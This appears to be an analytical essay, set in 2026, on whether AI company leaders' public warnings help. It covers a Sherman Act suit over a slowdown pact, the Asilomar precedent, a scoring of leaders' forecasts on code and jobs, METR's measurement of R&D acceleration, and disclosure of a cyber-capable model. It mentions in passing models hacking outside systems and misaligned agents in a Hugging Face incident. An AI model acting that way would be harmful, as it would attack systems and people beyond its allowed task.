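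Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) found that the plaintiffs had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They relied on press reports and executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They described the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cited the waiver request as proof that the companies understood what they were doing. They did not claim that the safety fears were fake.

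The case has weaknesses. Companies that separately reach the same conclusion have not made an agreement, and it is hard to identify the terms of one in the statement "Dario is right". But the case does show a conflict for leaders who hope to reassure their rivals. Vague endorsements give rivals little reason for confidence. A precise promise to slow down if the others do would reassure them far more, but it would be legally riskier because it would look far more like a contract.

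The waiver has little support in government. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Companies can't request an equivalent waiver in the EU, which abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

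Companies may not need a waiver for much of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a proposed plan. One expert thought the engineers' case might rule out weighing safety against competition at all. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect people on their own.

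The legally safest way to set a common limit on the pace of AI development is a law that applies to everyone. Even the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Public statements aimed at lawmakers are therefore less risky than those aimed at competitors, but they leave the companies waiting for lawmakers, who act slowly.

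### A moratorium that held

Unlike the AI companies, molecular biologists in the 1970s publicly asked their competitors to stop certain work, and their competitors stopped.

By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some of them worried about what they might create. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to combine genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, with DNA that could enter a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique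 and stood to gain from using it. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to prepare guidelines.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They argued for days about how dangerous the work was. On the last evening, lawyers told them that laboratories could be liable for accidents, which seems to have focused their attention. The next day a large majority backed rules that would replace the moratorium and match the precautions to the estimated risk. Biologists could do the safer experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones would require sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few would remain on hold. The NIH issued detailed guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

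By most accounts, scientists around the world observed the moratorium. The letter gave each laboratory reason to think it would not fall behind by waiting, because its leading competitors had signed it. It is harder to show that the pause prevented any harm. The feared organisms never appeared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 as researchers became convinced that most of the work was safe.

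The comparison with AI companies fails in several ways. Berg and his colleagues named the experiments they wanted to stop and stopped doing them. Amodei asked only for a slower pace, and nobody has yet defined what would be too fast. The biologists competed for credit more than revenue, and most worked at universities, where a delay of several months was annoying but not ruinous. Their funder, the NIH, could also enforce the resulting guidelines, though these did not bind private companies such as Genentech, which Boyer co-founded two months before the guidelines came out.

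In a 2008 *Nature* article, Berg recalled that most of the scientists in his field had worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He thought that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would be too late to repeat what happened at Asilomar, and they already dominate frontier AI.

### Promises the public can enforce

A statement can also constrain the company whose leader makes it. The company has a reason to keep a promise, even when it becomes inconvenient, if the promise is specific, outsiders can see whether the company keeps it, and somebody can penalize the company for breaking it.

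Leaders usually face little penalty for breaking a public commitment. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. The penalty is then mainly embarrassment, which critics are good at causing. David Sacks, a former Trump official who is sceptical of calls for a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks had no wish to help Amodei, but he was holding Anthropic to its leader's words, as this argument requires.

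Embarrassment can put pressure on a company only if people find out what it did. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Embedded evaluators could help the public learn of such problems sooner. According to Constantin, Anthropic's evaluators work in its offices on company equipment and may publish their findings. Some public promises also carry legal weight, since US regulators can pursue businesses that deceive consumers or investors.

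But accountability also gives leaders a good reason to make vague promises or none at all, because they know that critics, regulators and plaintiffs will quote those promises back to them.

### The race to the top

Amodei's favourite argument is that safety can spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and talented people choose to work there partly for that reason. Rival companies find out why they are losing candidates and adopt the practice too. This requires publicity, because candidates have to know about the practice for it to attract them.

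Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media.

This is one chief executive's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the story, but it is plausible. More than 1,200 employees, including some senior executives, had signed the July statement within about a day, so a company with a poor reputation for safety could expect to lose people it wants. Altman's matching pledge on evaluators is the clearest public example of one company copying another, although it may have had little to do with recruitment. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to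 avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Rivals are likely to copy the practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, and to skip the more demanding ones. A company risks much less by giving an evaluator a desk than by holding back a model for three months while a competitor sells its own. Amodei's plan reflects this, since he expected companies to need coordination before they would limit their pace. But easy practices can make demanding ones possible later. Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and a company that already has them will find such an agreement easier to join.

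A more troubling problem is that the race to the top works best for the company in front. Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices but "also accelerates the field". The idea therefore gives a safety-minded company a lasting reason to stay near the front, though Amodei insists it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. No one has measured whether the good practices such a company spreads outweigh the harm from the speed it adds.

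### A say for the people affected

The remaining argument is about fairness. AI may change most people's work, security and politics. People should have a say in decisions that affect them so deeply, and they cannot have an informed say about things they have never heard of. Company leaders know some of those things, so on this view they have a duty to tell the public about them, even if doing so has no measurable effect on risk. Amodei accepts a version of this view, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

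A leader can tell the public about a decision without letting the public make it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, then asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He wanted readers to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. A leader who announces the danger, designs the remedy and runs one of the companies has given up little control.

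The biologists faced the same complaint from Senator Edward Kennedy, who objected that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to them and appointed a review board of local residents. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the residents recommended that the research go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977.

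The Cambridge case is about the best historical answer to Karpf. The scientists' public warning gave residents an issue to demand a vote on, though the scientists had not offered them one. But the residents already had a council with power over what happened in their city, and people worried about an AI company's next training run have no obvious equivalent.

### Does publicity speed up the race?

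The damage from public warnings could outweigh all of these benefits. A leader who announces that AI will soon outperform Nobel laureates also tells investors where to put their money, rivals what is possible and governments what they stand to lose. This could attract more money and competitors, which would speed up progress and leave less time for safety work. This is the most serious objection to public warnings because it applies even when they are accurate and sincere.

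Fear of dangerous technologies, including AI, has repeatedly persuaded people to build them. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American programme. In 2015 Altman suggested the project that became OpenAI to Musk, arguing that if nobody could stop AI, somebody other than Google should build it first. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that AI could kill everyone, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Musk launched xAI within months of signing a letter that called for a pause.

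The usual reply is that investors, rivals and states would learn of the progress anyway, and they often do. Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency because it could see the product, and China published its national AI plan in 2017, after a DeepMind program had beaten the world's best Go players in front of huge audiences. Rivals can even infer progress from silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

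Warnings clearly don't frighten investors away, but it is harder to tell from recent investment whether they attract them. In September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That same week OpenAI, which had put off its stock market listing on safety grounds, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. But Anthropic had also reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, which were better reasons to buy shares than a leader's warnings.

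The reply is stronger now than it was ten years ago. When few people took advanced AI seriously, a warning could introduce a rich listener to the idea, which seems to be roughly what happened with OpenAI. By 2026 everyone with the money to compete had heard of it. Rivals can also test each other's models and hire each other's staff. Most voters and legislators can do neither, so they would lose more information than rivals would if leaders kept quiet.

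The reply is weaker for discoveries that are still secret, because just knowing that something works helps a competitor. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method in detail. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. DeepSeek may have been well on its way already, but its researchers at least learned from the announcement that the approach was worth pursuing. A leader who describes what a model can do to a hospital's computers helps competitors much less than one who reveals which training method produced the improvement, and legislators rarely need to know the method.

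## How accurate have leaders been about the pace of progress and about jobs?

A warning helps people prepare only if it is roughly right about what is coming and when. Outsiders can check some of the forecasts that AI company leaders have made with specific dates, and in 2026 the leaders' companies released internal measurements relevant to several others.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, a reader needs its exact words, its date, a deadline and a measurable outcome. The wording alone makes many statements impossible to score. In September 2024 Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038, but he only called it possible, so he would not be wrong if superintelligence hadn't arrived by either date.

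A forecast is more useful with a probability. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and said he had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" in this (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. At 75 percent, the middle of that range, Amodei would score about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. Someone who says 50 percent every time always scores 0.25. A single score means little, because even well-judged forecasts of 75 percent should be wrong a quarter of the time. An average over dozens of forecasts would mean a lot more, but leaders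 seldom give probabilities.

What others expected at the time also matters. At the same CFR event, Amodei said AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. A month later, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI development in 12 to 18 months. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, expected AI to generate 95 percent of code within about five years. Amodei therefore took a greater risk of being wrong than the others, and would have deserved more credit if he had been right.

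### Six forecasts

The forecasts below come from five occasions. They are too few to rank the speakers, but they include errors in both directions.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, December 2024 | On 2025: "I think the progress is going to get harder" | End of 2025 | Pretraining stalled at OpenAI, but models improved quickly by other means | Mostly wrong |
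| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Far short across the industry, and disputed even at Anthropic | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be" where "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | True of some engineers at frontier companies | Missed, though hedged |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | "over the next five to 10 years" AI will "start moving towards" general intelligence | 2030 to 2035 | Deadline not passed | Open |
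| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in one to five years | May 2030 | Less hiring of young people in some occupations, no mass unemployment | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI produced major new results in mathematics | Met |

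Whether the 90 percent forecast was right depends partly on whose code Amodei meant. He was answering a question about employment, so the natural reading is that he meant programmers in general, and on that reading he was badly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the forecast to be right.

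A kinder reading is that he meant Anthropic. About seven months after the forecast, he said it was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and some companies it works with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopted this reading and still doubted the claim. The dispute may come from differences in which code was counted. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas its figure of over 80 percent for May 2026 covers only code merged into production. The stricter count leaves out some of Claude's work, so the true share may have been close to 90 percent by then. That would make the forecast about eight months late at one of the companies most likely to fulfil it.

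His twelve-month forecast came closer. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI had written all his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). But someone who runs an AI coding tool is not a typical programmer.

Altman's forecast came true, most clearly in mathematics and computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the computer-checked proof. But an insight can be novel without being this significant, and Altman's forecast of "novel insights" was arguably already true when he wrote it. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain small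 grids of numbers.

Pichai was partly right when he said at the end of 2024 that "the low-hanging fruit is gone". OpenAI's figures later showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. As thezvi points out, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. These gains were large. According to Anthropic, its best model in early 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

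Hassabis's forecast will be hard to judge even in 2035, because almost any progress could count as starting to move towards general intelligence. His date was still early by the standards of his field. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

Outsiders who publish detailed schedules have also made errors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that AI's contribution to AI research was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Many readers had thought that scenario absurdly fast.

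Amodei thinks his own record is good. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small for a forecast about the next decade, but it is several times the whole length of the forecast about code, and it would matter to a legislator deciding what to do this session.

### The jobs warning so far

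The period covered by Amodei's warning about jobs has more than three years left. The unemployment part will be easy to check because the US government publishes the rate every month. It was 4.2 percent when he spoke. The part about entry-level white-collar jobs will be harder to check because there is no agreed count of them, and he did not explain whether new jobs would offset lost ones. Other forecasters expected much less disruption. In January 2025 the World Economic Forum used a survey of large employers to project that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 from all causes and 170 million would appear.

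The best evidence in Amodei's favour comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software. They compared people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Relative to past trends, employment in the exposed group was 15 percent lower in July 2025 and 19 percent lower in June 2026. Older workers showed no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines were concentrated where AI replaces a worker's tasks rather than helps with them.

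Most of the 19 percent gap came from employers hiring fewer beginners, and the researchers present it as a description, not as proof that AI was the cause. It therefore does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs to AI. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, sets out the researchers' reasons for caution. The gap shrinks after they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The result also depends more on the choice of statistical model once they adjust for each firm's overall hiring.

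Evidence from France is similar. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests at least part of the decline has another cause, such as a weak economy, which would hurt beginners in every occupation.

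American unemployment data also show less disruption than the payroll records. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is usually highest in summer. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young workers without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were left out of the official rate raised the graduates' rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

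In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But a survey like this cannot detect the main change in the payroll data, because graduates who were never hired would not report losing a job.

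These studies suggest that some young people are finding it harder to start a career in certain occupations, and that AI may be part of the reason. They fall far short of showing that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear. The Stanford gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, and only in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson himself said in August that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

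Amodei would probably reply that employment trends shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line. He told the CFR audience that AI would make programmers more productive as long as they still had to do small parts of the job, such as specifying what a program is for. He expected AI to take over those "little islands" one by one until none were left. On this theory, employment holds up for years and then falls quickly, so stable employment figures in 2026 don't refute him, but they would look the same if he were wrong. The theory would be easier to test if he named an occupation in which he expects AI to replace workers first, and said by when.

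### What companies' own measurements support

Claims about the pace of AI are in one way easier to settle than claims about jobs, because the companies already have much of the relevant data. In the autumn of 2026, evidence from three of them differed somewhat.

OpenAI's figures concern perplexity. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. To find its perplexity on a text, researchers take the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next and calculate

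perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model, 0.69 for the second, and zero for a perfect predictor.

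Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later techniques mainly make use of it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences on this scale can accompany large differences in ability. Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came in 2026, which supports the claim that progress has sped up.

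Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because OpenAI does not release the model as it was straight after pretraining. The scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and which texts it uses for the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text that its models had not seen in training. According to thezvi, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement; thezvi doubted this but thought it possible.

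Outsiders can try the same method on models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used the perplexity and release date of 19 such models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress would have continued even if perplexity had stayed the same. If this is also true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the kind of limit on perplexity that Altman and Brockman favour could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He also notes that companies might find ways to make perplexity look worse than it is. For example, a model that never produced the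 letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

The OpenAI post includes a forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. The range is unusually precise, but nobody has defined what would count as transformative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

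Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and greater investment. Yet by September, AI was producing 91.3 percent of the company's code changes. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) explains that both could be true because only 11.9 percent of the changes were autonomous, meaning that a human had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

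Even if Amodei's forecast about code had been right, it would have been a poor guide to the pace of AI. Suppose writing code takes up 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model. If AI did all of it instantly, the other 70 percent would remain, and development would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports the same effect among its own staff, who now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

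DeepMind's message changed within weeks. On 29 November its leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, or AI's help may have been keeping progress on its old trend when it would otherwise have slowed. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have neither the index nor the data behind it. They can see only that Google is releasing models faster, which it could do without making each one much better.

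Anthropic claims the largest effects, and outsiders have examined its evidence most closely. Some of its figures are uncertain. In late 2025 Amodei described teams as roughly ten times more productive. In March 2026, with a stronger model, 130 of the company's research staff gave a median estimate of four times, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and how its questions were framed.

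Anthropic writes that progress is accelerating because the length of tasks that models can complete now doubles every four months, when it used to double every seven. In the examples it gives from its own models, task length grew 22-fold in one year, from four minutes to an hour and a half, and then eightfold in the next, to 12 hours. These examples don't show acceleration, though the claim may still be true of the best models from all companies.

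The most informative test came from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) stresses how much this estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

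This broadly supports Amodei's September claims about Anthropic, that AI was advancing much faster and that AI itself was the main reason. It gives less support to his claim that the same thing was starting across the industry, which fits poorly with DeepMind's October report. Readers also have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the cuts.

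METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but, unlike the company, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Public tests can't settle such disagreements for much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of publicly available models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

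### When the date is wrong

Amodei told the CFR audience that progress might stop and his forecast might prove wrong, in which case people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

Tornado warnings offer some evidence that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, presumably because residents had learned to ignore them. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. AI warnings are much rarer and vaguer, so the size of the effect may differ, but people could plausibly learn to ignore them too.

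Getting the timing wrong can discredit an otherwise sound concern. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Sceptics still cite the original remark when anyone predicts that AI will take jobs, and few of them mention the correction.

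Listeners should treat a forecast that comes true late differently from one that gets the direction wrong. AI did come to write around 90 percent of code at frontier companies, less than a year after Amodei's deadline. Someone who dismissed his forecast entirely would have been further from the truth than someone who assumed it would take three times as long. But a good record on capabilities is weak evidence of good judgement about employment, which depends on employers, customers and laws as much as on models. Listeners should therefore judge Amodei's forecasts about code and jobs separately.

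It can make sense to act on a warning from someone who is often wrong. Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion in damage, and $10 billion of precautions would halve the chance of it. The precautions are worth buying if the chance of an attack without them is above 10 percent. Suppose also that officials initially put the chance at 40 percent and halve their estimate each time a predicted date passes without an attack. Their estimate falls to 10 percent after two misses and 5 percent after a third, so they stop paying for the precautions. If models have grown more capable in the meantime, the officials stop when the danger is greatest.

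Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Businesses and governments spent about $300 billion repairing software before the year 2000, very little failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. The same could happen to Amodei's September warning of a hijacked internet, which has a deadline of September 2027. He assumed that agents would stay as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, so a year without a hijacking would not prove him wrong if companies had fixed the misalignment. Judging his prediction fairly would mean testing whether the agents of 2027 had the skills he predicted, which would probably require access to models the companies have not released.

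## How should leaders disclose security dangers and incidents?

A chief executive who is wrong about jobs may mislead people, but one who warns about a weakness in computer security might help criminals exploit it. If a company discovers that its newest model can break into banks, the banks need to hear about it early and in detail so they can find and repair their weaknesses. But criminals could use the same details to break in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm.

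### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have dealt with this dilemma for decades. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program takes roughly these steps:

1. Report it privately to whoever maintains the program, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. Set a date for publication. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.
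3. Wait while the maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and send it to users.
4. Publish the details. If the patch arrives in time, Project Zero first gives users another 30 days to install it.

The private report gives the maintainers a head start on attackers, and the deadline pressures any who would rather ignore the problem. Publication lets other researchers check the patch and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

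The details of a security flaw are hard to keep secret once people know the flaw exists. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software companies prepared patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that there was a flaw but asked other researchers not to speculate about it before his talk in August. One of them guessed the main idea within two weeks, and a security firm that knew the details then published them by accident.

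Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has an owner who can fix it, but a general AI capability has no such owner and can't be patched. If a model is good at finding flaws in all sorts of software, thousands of maintainers, many of them volunteers, need a warning at once. The company can hold back its own model, but competitors will probably build something similar within months, so nobody knows how long defenders have. The company also built the capability it is warning about and may hope to sell it.

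### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). It gave a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not put the model on sale.

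Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. For everyone else, Anthropic published a description of the model in a risk report and a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not commercially available, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted.

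The partners had a fairly short head start. *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*, from mythos.one, reports that the public got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, on 9 June, while Mythos 5, a less restricted version, stayed limited to selected users. The public release came 63 days after the announcement, whereas Project Zero allows 90 days for a single flaw. The comparison is rough because of Fable 5's safeguards, but maintainers with many serious flaws to repair might well have wanted longer.

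Some people suspected a publicity exercise. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which users asked whether the fuss was hype and recalled GPT-2. OpenAI had held that model back in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

The comparison with GPT-2 is partly fair, but Anthropic's claim was much easier to check. OpenAI had worried about how people might misuse a model that wrote convincing text. Anthropic claimed that its model had found specific bugs in software that other people maintain. The maintainers can confirm or deny each bug, and their patches are often public. The claim got the most attention in the first weeks, when it was hardest to check because most patches could not be ready yet.

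### Cryptographic results that everyone could read

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced two sets of results about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic published one set in full, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept the other secret. For about a week, much of the public confused the two.

The published results concern protection against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, though nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued replacement standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). An internal Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack these problems.

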